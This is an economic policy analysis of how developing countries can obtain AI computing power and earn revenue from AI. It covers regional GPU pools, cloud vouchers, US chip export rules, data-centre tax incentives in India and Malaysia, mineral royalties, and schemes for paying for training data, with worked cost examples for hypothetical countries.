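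At the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, participants proposed something similar for the developing world. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's Call to Action also urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reported no budget, host country or starting date for the pools. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI, which could in principle pay for some of this work.

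Judging by the numbers above, a first pool would not need much money. A centre of 1,000 GPUs would cost about $40 million, and at 80% use it could supply 7 million GPU-hours a year, nearly three times Gitau's estimate for Africa. The proposed Africa AI Fund, which CSIS's *An Open Door* describes, is for $60 billion, but it is meant to develop the continent's whole AI ecosystem, so the two sums are not directly comparable. Still, a compute pool could start long before anyone raised $60 billion.

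Members may find it harder to agree on terms than to raise the money. They have to settle which country gets the building, the jobs and the electricity contract, who pays when a member falls behind on its payments, and whose laws protect a ministry's health records when they are stored in another member country. Each member also has to trust that the host will not put its own users first when the centre is full.

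### Vouchers and set-aside capacity

A government that gives its researchers vouchers for foreign cloud services does not have to build a data centre or pay for idle machines. In the Country L example, 1.4 million GPU-hours a year would cost about $4.2 million at $3 an hour, compared with $11 million for the country's own lightly used pool. In Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, Rajesh Nambiar, an Indian industry leader, proposed such cloud credits alongside shared GPU clusters. Large cloud companies also supply software tools and technical support, which Singh's interviewees found missing from India's pool.

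The drawback of renting computing power abroad is that the money leaves the country, in dollars. If the local currency loses a fifth of its value, each foreign GPU-hour costs 25% more in that currency. Subbarao listed rupee pricing as one of the real benefits of the Indian scheme. Some government work cannot be done abroad because the law requires the data to stay in the country. Vouchers can also tie researchers to one company's tools, unless they can spend them with any approved provider, including local ones.

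Companies can also give compute away. Kerimi's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* treats compute as aid in kind, alongside data and skills. An hour on an otherwise idle machine costs its owner little more than the electricity, about 14 cents in the example above, but is worth up to $3 to the recipient. However, the donor will want the machines back when paying customers appear, and a fine-tuning run that stops halfway may be useless.

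A binding reservation of computing capacity is more useful than a gift. Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre with 10,000 GPUs in Country M, and the permit reserves 2% of them for local users. At 80% use, those 200 GPUs would supply 1.4 million GPU-hours a year, about as much as Country L would get from 790 GPUs of its own at 20% use. The company would earn less, so it might ask for cheaper land or power in return.

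### Who may buy the chips

A country that can afford GPUs may still be unable to get them. India's government notes that GPUs come mainly from one country, and the pool's suppliers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google) are all American. US export rules cover advanced chips with American designs even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, so the US government can decide who receives them.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation that would have let a small group of close allies buy advanced chips freely and limited how many most other countries, including India, could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, but kept many of the older controls, which are aimed mainly at China. Two months later, it published a plan to offer allies and partners a "full-stack" export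 package of chips, models and software.

The abandoned rule would have capped a developing country's purchases but told it in advance how much it could buy. A package for partners sets no such cap, but the country has to become a partner and may have to accept American models and software along with the chips. Countries with more to offer are likely to do better. Few low-income countries have the strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States that the World Bank found among the countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains.

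China offers an alternative to Western technology. In September 2024 it announced an action plan to help other countries build AI capacity, and its Digital Silk Road programme exports Chinese digital technology. CSIS, an American think tank, expects US controls and the high cost of Western systems to make China's offer more attractive to poorer countries. It also warns that buyers may come to depend on Chinese systems and workers, and may face surveillance. In 2025 China had more to offer in models than in chips. Of 22 models that CSIS says Chinese labs developed alone that year, only two were trained on Chinese chips.

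Export rules also affect the shared centres, because a seller needs permission to ship chips to the host country. If relations between Washington and that country break down, every member of the pool could lose its supply of new chips. Vouchers remove the need to import hardware, but the cloud company still has to follow its home government's rules. Buying from several suppliers helps less here than it does for AI services, because so few companies make competitive GPUs.

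### What the machines leave behind

Developers have used India's pool to build AI models. Sarvam AI has launched language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Gnani.AI has launched a speech-to-speech model, and BharatGen has launched a set of multilingual models. The developers keep the intellectual property. The mission's hackathons and challenges have also led to 62 prototypes and 20 AI tools in use in public institutions. PIB said that many Indian models beat leading international systems on several measures, but it did not name the models or the measures.

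The Indian government may recover some of its spending on compute. It is due to take 1–2% of the AI startup Sarvam in return for subsidised access, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026). A funding round valued the company at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15–30 million. That would be a good return on one company, but the programme also supports many projects that will never have a market value.

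Critics of compute subsidies think the money would do more elsewhere. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, applies the standard test of whether something would happen without public money. The cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls every year whether or not India pays for it, so a compute subsidy mostly gets India there a few years sooner, and the GPUs go out of date within a few years. Sahdev would spend more on data in India's many languages, which nobody else will collect. Subbarao similarly argues that even 50,000 H100s cannot make up for having too little text in Indian languages.

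This argument is strong against a large pool but weaker against a small one. Falling costs help only people who have some access, and a graduate who cannot get a GPU for four years may leave the country or the field. The compute these people need is also cheap. InkubaLM, a compact South African model, covers Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiXhosa and Zulu, and CSIS cites an estimate that small language models use less than a fifth of the energy of large ones. A country that trains no models can still use GPUs to test foreign ones. In November 2026, a UN scientific panel found that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

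Depreciation also affects how long a contract should be. If the world price of a GPU-hour started at $3 and fell by 30% a year, it would drop to about $1.03 in the fourth year, below the $1.34 average that providers bid in India. A government with a five-year contract at that average would then pay more than the market price. But GPU prices may not fall that fast, given how quickly Nvidia's sales are growing. Shorter contracts would leave the government free to switch, though providers would charge more for taking the risk.

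For Country L, $4 million a year in vouchers or a share of a regional centre would probably be enough to begin with. It could spend the $7 million saved by not having its own pool on engineers' salaries and on recordings and texts in its own languages, which would still be useful after today's chips are obsolete.

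## Hosting data centres and selling power and minerals

A country can earn money from foreign data centre operators by hosting their facilities and supplying land, electricity and water, rather than only paying to rent computing power from them. The operators' customers may live anywhere. Many governments want to host data centres, which accounted for more than a fifth of the value of new-build foreign investment projects worldwide in 2025, or over $270 billion, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an Indian government explainer. But the Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) warns that most of a data centre's economic value comes from the AI applications it supports, which usually generate returns where people use them.

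### What a 100-megawatt centre pays

A 100-megawatt data centre running at 80% load uses about 700 gigawatt-hours a year (100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $56 million a year. If each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling, as in the earlier example, the centre can power about 71,000 GPUs and supply 500 million GPU-hours a year. At $3 an hour, those sell for $1.5 billion, so the host country's electricity makes up less than 4% of the price.

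The example assumes that the site costs $3.5 billion, with $2.5 billion for chips and other machines and $1 billion for land, buildings, power equipment and cooling. That is about $49,000 per GPU, within the range of recent purchases. It also assumes a 25% profit tax and a local operating company that reports a profit equal to 15% of its costs, a formula that India accepts.

| Income for the host country | Yearly amount | Main uncertainty |
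|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales at 8 cents | $56 million | Most of it pays for generating the power |
| Levy of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $7 million | Discounts often cancel it |
| Property tax of 1% | $35 million | $10 million if machines are exempt |
| Profit tax on the local company | $28 million | $5 million if a foreign company owns the machines |
| Wages of 100 permanent staff at $20,000 | $2 million | Construction jobs are extra but temporary |

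The government would collect between $22 million and $70 million a year from the three taxes. Even the lower figure is more than twice the $9 million profit that foreign AI companies would earn from Country L's residents in the small case, so hosting can bring a small country more than taxing its own AI users could.

The figures depend heavily on the chips, which make up most of the property tax base but lose value quickly. If their value falls evenly over four years and the company replaces them only at the end, the property tax averages about $26 million. Profit tax depends on who owns the chips. A local company that owns them has costs of about $750 million a year, mostly depreciation, and reports a profit of $113 million. If it owns only the building, its costs are about $125 million and its profit is $19 million. The whole operation might earn $450 million at a 30% margin, so even when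 the local company owns the chips, it reports only a quarter of the profit in the host country.

Selling electricity helps only if the country has it to spare. A utility that can supply the centre for 7 cents per kilowatt-hour makes a profit of $7 million a year. If it has to burn imported fuel and its cost rises to 10 cents, it loses $14 million a year, which other customers or taxpayers cover. If people use 100 kilowatt-hours each a year in Country L and 1,000 in Country M, the centre would raise national demand by almost a quarter in Country L and by less than 1% in Country M.

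### Tax breaks in India

Google plans to spend $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, including a data centre of about 1,000 megawatts. The state capped its incentives for the project at 220 billion rupees, according to The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22,000 cr as incentives* (2025). At 86 rupees to the dollar, that is about $2.6 billion, or 17% of the investment. This comes to $256 million for each 100 megawatts. The host would need nearly twelve years to recover that from the worst-case taxes in the example, and almost the whole four-year life of the first chips to recover it from the best-case taxes.

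The package includes a 25% discount on land, a 10% subsidy on plant and machinery, and a refund of the state's sales tax on construction, capped at 22 billion rupees. Telangana Today also reports a discount on electricity of one rupee per kilowatt-hour for 15 years. For a 100-megawatt centre at 80% load, this discount costs Andhra Pradesh about $8 million a year, slightly more than the 1-cent levy in the example would collect. The state capped the discount at 48 billion rupees in total, which Google's centre would use up in about seven years at full size and 80% load.

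Other states compete for the same companies. Karnataka offers a 10% subsidy on up to 10 acres of land outside the Bengaluru urban district and a five-year exemption from electricity duty. One of its officials said Andhra Pradesh's subsidies were much higher, according to The News Minute's *Inside the subsidies for Google’s Vizag data centre amid Andhra-Karnataka spar*. In May 2026 Andhra Pradesh also allotted the Indian conglomerate Reliance more than 800 acres at a 25% discount for a data centre costing over 1.08 trillion rupees ($12.6 billion), according to Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh government allots 800 acres to Reliance* (2026).

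India's national government also offers a tax holiday. The Finance Act became law on 30 March 2026, according to Daily Excelsior's *Govt notifies Finance Act 2026* (2026). Under the Act, foreign cloud companies pay no Indian tax on income from the global services they run in Indian data centres, up to the 2046–47 tax year. They must buy the data centre services from an Indian company and reach Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Both Indian companies pay ordinary profit tax. If the data centre company belongs to the same group as its foreign customer, tax officials accept a profit of 15% of its costs without detailed checks.

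The holiday is aimed at the business that could most easily go elsewhere, such as serving customers in Europe, which a company can do from India, Malaysia or the Gulf. India keeps some tax on sales to Indian customers, but the more the foreign company charges its reseller, the less profit the reseller has left to tax. In the 100-megawatt example, the exempt profit would be about $337 million a year, and a 25% tax on it would bring in $84 million. India gives up that sum only if the company would have come without the holiday.

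Companies and tax officials may also disagree about which income the exemption covers. International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus* explains that it applies to income arising from buying data centre services in India, but buying a service is normally a cost. The article also notes that the foreign company cannot own or operate any of the physical infrastructure. If that includes the chips, the Indian company would have to own them, and India's profit tax would be closer to $28 million than to $5 million.

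In August 2026 Parliament made the tax holiday easier to claim. The government no longer has to approve each foreign company and each data centre, and the Indian operator may now lease its building instead of owning it (PRS Legislative Research, *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, 2026). The president signed the change on 17 August (Outlook Business, *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent*, 2026). Removing the approvals cuts delay and uncertainty, but the government also loses an opportunity to ask for something in return, such as computing time for Indian universities.

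The Tony Blair Institute calls this kind of competition a race to the bottom and wants countries in the Global South to agree on a common set of demands. Governments may also overestimate what tax breaks achieve. In the example, the levy and the property tax together cost the company $42 million a year, while a three-month delay costs it $375 million in sales. A reliable grid connection and a quick permit are therefore probably worth more to the company than a tax break. But a company choosing between two equally good sites will take the cheaper one, and a common set of demands would help most in that case.

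### Water and power in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, became a major data centre location after Singapore paused approvals for new ones from 2019 to 2022. Johor received $35 billion of investment, including projects by Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The property consultancy JLL expects capacity there to grow eightfold to 7,000 megawatts. If that capacity ran at 80% load, a levy of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $490 million a year.

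The burden on residents grows with the industry. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200 households. At that rate, 7,000 megawatts of data centres would use as much electricity as about 3 million households. In 2026, residents of southern Johor protested against one complex in the country's first such demonstrations.

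Johor now limits the water it supplies to data centres. In late 2025 it banned the two most water-intensive types, which could need up to 50 million litres a day. Applicants had asked for a total of 73 million litres of treated water a day, and the state approved 21 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). That is 1.05% of the state's average production and supplies 19 operating centres. In November 2026 the state government denied that data centres were causing reservoir levels to fall, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026).

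The denial is plausible because data centres use only 1% of the water supply, but their capacity may grow eightfold. Some operators already use treated wastewater or closed cooling systems that need little fresh water. A federal minister warned in October that officials sometimes approve data centres without considering the available water (Alhadjri 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

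Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, is trying to keep more of the money from data centres. It requires 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems because data centres have historically brought "limited spillover to the local economy", the state's investment official Ng Sze Han told Reuters. Stricter rules may send some investment to Thailand, which the property firm Savills says is already getting more enquiries. Johor can be strict partly because it is close to Singapore, has stable infrastructure and already has many data centres. Few low-income countries have those advantages.

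### Kenya's guarantee and reserved capacity

In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. They planned to open it by May 2026 but had not started building. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that Kenya's president, William Ruto, said the centre would need a third of the country's roughly 3,000 megawatts of generating capacity. At Google's price per megawatt in Visakhapatnam, $1 billion pays for only about 67 megawatts, so Ruto was probably describing a much larger site built over many years.

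Money was also a problem. Microsoft and G42 asked the government to pay for a fixed amount of computing capacity every year, and talks broke down when it could not guarantee enough, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). The Treasury had also not approved funding for the project. A Kenyan official said discussions were continuing, and the partners may build something smaller, according to Quartz (2026). But Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described the project as suspended in August, and the headline of Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project" in September.

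Such a guarantee moves the risk of idle machines from the company to the taxpayer. If Country M promised to buy 10% of the 100-megawatt centre's output, it would owe $150 million a year for 50 million GPU-hours, more than five times as many as India had approved for 237 projects by August 2026. If its people used only 10 million of those hours, it would pay $120 million for hours nobody used.

A reserved-capacity clause instead puts the obligation on the company. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that governments set aside part of each centre for local start-ups, universities and research institutions. Reserving 2% of the 100-megawatt centre would provide 10 million GPU-hours a year, worth $30 million at $3 an hour, or four times what the 1-cent levy brings in. Those hours would cost the company about $1.1 million in electricity if the machines would otherwise stand idle, and the full $30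 million if it could have sold them all.

Whether such a clause is worth anything depends on its details. The contract has to specify who pays for the electricity, whether local users get current chips or old ones, and whether the company can interrupt their work to serve paying customers. It should also bind any later owner of the centre. Country L probably could not use 10 million GPU-hours, so it would do better with a right to sell unused hours back at an agreed price. At $1.50 an hour, 8 million unused hours would bring in $12 million a year.

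### What minerals bring in

Countries without spare electricity may still have minerals. According to the World Bank, developing countries produce several that AI hardware depends on. Governments usually charge mining companies a royalty, which is a percentage of the value of what they mine, and also tax their profits. If Country L exported $1 billion of copper a year at a 5% royalty, it would collect $50 million in royalties, about as much as it might get from the 100-megawatt centre.

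Little of that money would come from AI. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, would account for about 2% of world copper demand in 2030. By then they could also need more than a tenth of the current supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips and power equipment, but China refines nearly all of it.

Even a small increase in demand can make a country's mineral exports much more valuable by raising prices. Suppose data centres raise copper demand by 2%, and each 1% rise in price closes only half a percentage point of the gap between supply and demand. The price would then rise by about 4%. Country L's exports would be worth $40 million more, but the royalty would bring in only $2 million of that. A 30% tax on the remaining $38 million, nearly all of it profit, would bring in another $11 million. A country that expects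 AI to push up mineral prices should therefore make sure it can tax mining profits as well as charge royalties.

### Export bans and quotas

Some countries want to earn more than royalties from their minerals. Indonesia, which mines over half of the world's nickel, banned exports of raw nickel ore in January 2020 to make companies process it there. Its government says that exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. Chinese companies built most of the smelters and control about three quarters of the country's refining capacity.

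Export value overstates what Indonesia gained. Like data centres, smelters import equipment, send profits abroad and have received long tax holidays. The ban also forced local miners to sell ore to domestic smelters, usually for less than the world price. The smelters produced so much nickel that its price fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 a World Trade Organization panel upheld a European Union complaint against the ban. Indonesia appealed, but the WTO's appeals body has no judges, so the ruling has had no effect.

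The Democratic Republic of Congo used its dominance of cobalt mining to raise the price. It mined about 220,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly three quarters of the world total, and its growing output had pushed the price down to about $21,000 a tonne by February 2025. The government then stopped exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, which allow 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027. By the end of 2025 the price had reached about $50,000 a tonne.

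At those prices, 220,000 tonnes would sell for $4.6 billion and 96,600 tonnes for $4.8 billion. A 10% royalty would bring the government slightly more money from less than half the cobalt, and the rest could be sold later. The gain may not last, because high prices encourage battery makers to switch to cobalt-free batteries and Indonesia to produce more cobalt. Congo's mines produce cobalt alongside copper, so companies that keep mining copper have to store the cobalt or find another way to get it out of the country.

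Both policies depended on the country having a very large share of world supply. If Country L supplied 3% of the world's copper and banned exports of raw ore, most buyers would go elsewhere. Neither case is much evidence about AI, since most nickel goes into stainless steel and most cobalt into batteries for cars and electronics. Processing also takes a lot of electricity, so a country that cannot power a data centre will probably struggle to power a smelter.

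## Payment for data

Developing countries supply AI companies with data as well as minerals. Their people write posts, record songs, have X-rays taken and ask chatbots questions, and developers train models on this data, usually without paying. Governments, broadcasters and research groups have begun asking for payment but have collected little so far, partly because data is much harder to price than cobalt.

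### Why data is hard to price

Any number of companies can use the same data at once. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti studied the consequences in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Suppose a hospital in Country M has 100,000 chest X-rays with doctors' diagnoses, and five developers want them. Selling to all five does the most good, since copies cost almost nothing. But the five would then compete with each other, so each might pay only $300,000, for a total of $1.5 million. One developer might pay $2 million for exclusive access. The hospital earns more from the exclusive sale, but patients get fewer products at higher prices.

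Jones and Tonetti found a similar problem when companies own the data they collect. The companies hoard it, because a rival might use it to overtake them. If people own their data, they sell it to many buyers and weigh the income against the loss of privacy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this comes close to the best possible result. Banning data sales works badly, because each company then learns only from its own customers.

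One more piece of data adds very little to a large model. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. A 100,000-word novel has about 130,000 tokens, less than one part in 100 million of that total. In Jones and Tonetti's economic model, output rises with the amount of data raised to a small power. If that power is 0.06, doubling the amount of data raises output by only about 4%.

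Finally, a seller cannot take data back. An archive that has handed over a copy has nothing left to withhold, unlike a mining country, which can stop its shipments. A developer also cannot cleanly remove one source from a finished model without retraining it. A seller who wants a regular income needs data that keeps changing, such as daily news or crop prices, or has to keep the data and let buyers run software on it without taking a copy.

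### Paying for contribution

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is economists' standard way to divide the value that several parties create together. Each party's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose two archives hold overlapping collections of Hausa text. A developer could build a product worth $60,000 with either one, or $84,000 with both. The archives earn nothing without the developer, who needs at least one archive to earn anything. The three parties can join in six orders, and each party's share is the average of what it adds across them. Archive A adds $60,000 in the one order where it joins after the developer and before Archive B, $24,000 in the two orders where it joins last, and nothing in the three where it joins before the developer. Its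 share is $108,000 divided by six, or $18,000. Archive B also gets $18,000, and the developer gets the remaining $48,000.

The overlap keeps the archives' payments low. If they sell separately, neither can charge more than $24,000, because the developer would lose only that much by doing without it. If they merge into one seller, neither the seller nor the developer can produce any of the $84,000 without the other, so the Shapley value splits it equally. The archives then get $42,000 between them instead of $36,000.

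The exact Shapley method is unworkable for a national payment scheme because the developer would have to train a model on every combination of contributors, and twenty contributors can form more than a million. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed faster approximations in *Data Shapley* (2019), but they tested them on models far smaller than today's chatbots. Real schemes will probably base payments on a cruder measure, such as words or hours of audio.

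### Private licences

The best-paid sellers have large English-language archives, and most of them also publish new material every day. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million in cash and credits over five years, according to the Journal. Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon agreed to pay the New York Times $20–25 million a year. HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year deal worth $5,000 per book, with half going to the author.

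Data from sources that aren't famous sells for much less. In April 2024 Reuters reported going rates of about $0.001 per word of text, $1–2 per photo and $100–300 per hour of film. Suppose five newspapers in Country L have each printed 50,000 words a day for eleven years. Their archives would hold about a billion words, worth about $1 million at the text rate. Each later year's articles would bring in about $91,000.

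Developers pay large publishers partly to avoid being sued in American courts, a threat that a newspaper in Country L cannot make. The newspaper could still earn more by pooling its archive with others and by refusing exclusive contracts, so that it can sell the same billion words again.

### Licences that charge foreign companies

Researchers who build datasets in African languages often publish them under open licences. A foreign company can then use a dataset for free and sell the resulting product to the people who recorded the data. Some groups have written licences to prevent this.

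Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and colleagues developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which lets people in developing countries use data freely if they credit the source and share their own versions on the same terms. Users in richer countries have to agree to give something back, in money or in another form. Jenalea Rajab and colleagues described a similar licence, the Esethu licence, in *The Esethu Framework* (2025). They applied it to a set of isiXhosa speech recordings, intending fees from outside commercial users to pay for more recordings.

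Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, places more restrictions on the use of its data. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of spoken Māori from volunteers in ten days and used them to build speech recognition software. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, the broadcaster is the data's caretaker, not its owner. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, and the benefits must return to Māori people.

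Researchers and broadcasters are using all three licences, but none is known to have earned much money, and courts have not yet tested them against a large AI company. It is also hard to prove that a closed model was trained on a few hours of isiXhosa recordings. A developer abroad could get the free terms by working through a local start-up. A licence could prevent this by basing its threshold on company size instead of location. Meta's Llama licence does this, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

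Still, small fees can keep a dataset growing. If recording and transcribing an hour of speech costs $50, five foreign licences at $10,000 each would pay for another 1,000 hours.

### Statutory licences in India and Brazil

Under a statutory licence, a government sets the terms for everyone, so creators don't have to negotiate one by one. A committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed such a licence in December 2025. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) called the proposal "probably the most comprehensive attempt by a government" to pay for copyrighted works used in AI.

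Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owner could not refuse. Once they began earning money from an AI product, they would pay a fixed percentage of their worldwide gross revenue into a central pool, according to IP Helpdesk (2025), a European Commission service. A new non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to copyright societies, which would pay owners who had registered their works. The licence would also cover past training. A government-run committee would set the rate and review it every three years.

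India's IT ministry supported the plan, according to Storyboard18, but legal scholars found many problems with it. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* points out that Indian copyright law applies only in India, so developers could train their models elsewhere and still sell to Indians. The proposal doesn't exempt companies with low revenue, so even an Indian start-up that is losing money would have to pay. And each of the millions of creators sharing the pool would get a negligible amount.

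Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, expects large music labels and publishers to get nearly all the benefit. He thinks the scheme is really a tax on AI developers, and that if India wants such a tax, it should share the money more widely. Open Future similarly objects that the scheme would pay only copyright holders. A clinic's patients or a farmer who corrects a chatbot's advice would get nothing.

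The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared one by 4 October and had stopped communicating, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court has weakened the case for payment. On 24 July 2026 it refused to stop OpenAI from using the news agency ANI's articles, holding provisionally that training on them was "fair dealing", an exception in Indian copyright law. The main case continues, according to the law firm CMS. BananaIP's *AI Training, Copyright and Fair Dealing* explains that the court also found it had jurisdiction even though OpenAI's servers are abroad. That could help India enforce a royalty, but if the fair dealing finding stands, developers will have no reason to buy a licence unless Parliament requires them to pay.

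Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would give copyright holders a right to payment without fixing a rate. The Senate passed it in December 2024. Under the Senate's text, developers would have to disclose which protected works they used, and copyright holders could refuse to let their works be used. They could negotiate payment alone or as a group, taking into account the developer's size and the effect on competition. Two Brazilian lawyers warned that the amount would be hard to calculate, according to Interspace Music.

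The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has had the bill since March 2025. Agência Brasil reported in August 2026 that the bill's special committee had not met since November 2025 and that technology companies were lobbying against the copyright chapter. In its *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), from July, the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB Nacional considered the possibility that deputies would remove the chapter. After the October elections the government made the bill a priority for the end of the year, but as of 19 November it was still waiting for a vote, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026).

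### What a royalty would yield

If every AI company paid a royalty into one world pool, and the pool paid countries according to how much of the training data came from them, a country's income would be:

payment = royalty rate × industry revenue × country's share of the data used

A 2% rate would raise $10 billion a year for the pool in the small case and $200 billion in the large one. Suppose Country L supplied 0.01% of the data and Country M 0.05%. Both figures are far below the countries' shares of world population because most online text comes from richer countries. The table compares this rule with two others.

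| Rule | Country L, small case | Country M, small case | Country L, large case | Country M, large case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World pool, shared by data used | $1 million | $5 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| World pool, shared by population | $37 million | $122 million | $732 million | $2.4 billion |
| 2% of AI sales in the country | $0.6 million | $20 million | $30 million | $400 million |

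Sharing the pool by population would give Country L 37 times as much and Country M 24 times as much. But the money would no longer be a payment for data, since a country that supplied none would still get a share. Richer countries would have to agree to it, as they did to the voluntary Cali Fund for genetic data.

The 2% rate is an assumption, and economic theory could justify a higher one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, paying for every item of data at its marginal contribution would cost a share of revenue equal to the exponent mentioned above. If that exponent is 0.06, the fair rate is 6%, and all the payments in the first row triple. Country L would still get only $3 million in the small case. Split among 50,000 registered writers, musicians and journalists, that is $60 each before the costs of running the scheme.

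A country acting alone could not copy India's plan to charge AI companies a share of their worldwide revenue. If Country M charged 2%, the companies would owe $10 billion a year in the small case to keep customers who bring them $300 million in profit, so they would leave. If fifteen countries each charged 2%, together they would take the industry's entire 30% margin.

A charge on local sales only avoids this problem and is close to a digital services tax. But copyright treaties generally require countries to treat foreign authors like their own. If Country M collected $20 million from local sales and divided it according to whose data was used, its own creators would get about $10,000 and the rest would go abroad. Brazil's Senate text limits payments abroad by paying foreign owners only if their countries offer Brazilians the same right.

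### Deals over health data

Governments also hold health records, surveys and administrative files, which no author can license. Kenya's health agreement with the United States shows how hard it is to trade them. In the five-year agreement, signed in December 2025, the United States promised up to $1.6 billion, mainly for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, maternal health and outbreak surveillance (Cullinan, 2026, *Kenya's High Court Rules US Health MOU Is ‘Unconstitutional’*). Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million, so the widely reported figure of about $2.5 billion includes Kenya's own contribution.

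An addendum covered data sharing. An early draft gave the United States unrestricted access to Kenyan health data. After protests, the negotiators made sharing subject to Kenyan law. African countries that sign these deals must also agree to supply samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens within five days.

A consumer group and Senator Okiya Omtatah challenged the deal in court, and judges suspended it within weeks. On 8 December 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi declared the agreement and its addendum void because the government had not met the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability. She also refused to delay the ruling for 30 days, according to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026). The court also found the safeguards for medical information inadequate, according to allAfrica's *Kenya to Appeal Ruling Declaring US Health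 Deal Unconstitutional* (2026). The government will appeal and says it will obey the ruling in the meantime. If it loses only on public participation, it could sign much the same deal after a proper consultation, but if the finding on safeguards stands, it would have to rewrite the terms.

Nobody can tell what Kenya was paid for its data. The American money comes to about $320 million a year, or roughly $6 per Kenyan, but most of it is for medicines and health services. Kenya needed those urgently after the United States cut health aid in 2025, so it was in a weak position to bargain over its data. A separate data contract would make the price clear. It could set a fee, a share of income from any product built with the data, and a date for deleting the records, and it could ban passing them to other companies.

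In 2000 Iceland gave the company deCODE an exclusive licence to build a database of the nation's health records, in return for about $1 million a year (roughly $3.50 per Icelander) plus a capped share of profits. In 2003 the Supreme Court found that the law did not protect privacy well enough, and deCODE never built the database. The price is a poor guide to what Country L could charge, because Iceland had unusually complete medical and family records.

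### Paid labelling

People can also earn money by preparing data for AI companies, for example by marking objects in photos or rating a chatbot's answers. Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI paid the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text, while Sama's workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Experts earn far more. In October 2025 the American company Mercor said its contractors, many of them professionals such as doctors and lawyers, earned over $85 an hour on average.

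Even at low pay, labelling can bring in more than royalties. If 10,000 people in Country M worked 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour, they would earn $40 million, eight times the country's small-case royalty. But companies can withdraw the work suddenly, as when Scale AI's labelling platform Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024. Models are also taking over simple labelling, so countries that train specialists to check medical or legal answers have better prospects than those that compete on low wages.

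### Making companies pay

A developer who has to pay for data can look for a substitute, such as synthetic data, which AI models generate. In the Hausa example, suppose the developer could use free synthetic text to build a product worth $50,000. The two archives together would then add $34,000 instead of $84,000. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that poorer countries could earn much from data, and cheap substitutes strengthen their case.

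Synthetic data works worst where real data is scarcest, since a model trained on little text in a language cannot write good examples of it. Recordings of rural accents and images from a poorly lit clinic are also hard to generate. But the people who would use products built on this data often have little money, so developers may do without the data instead of paying for it. The best customers for Country L's data may be aid agencies and its own ministries, which want tools that work locally.

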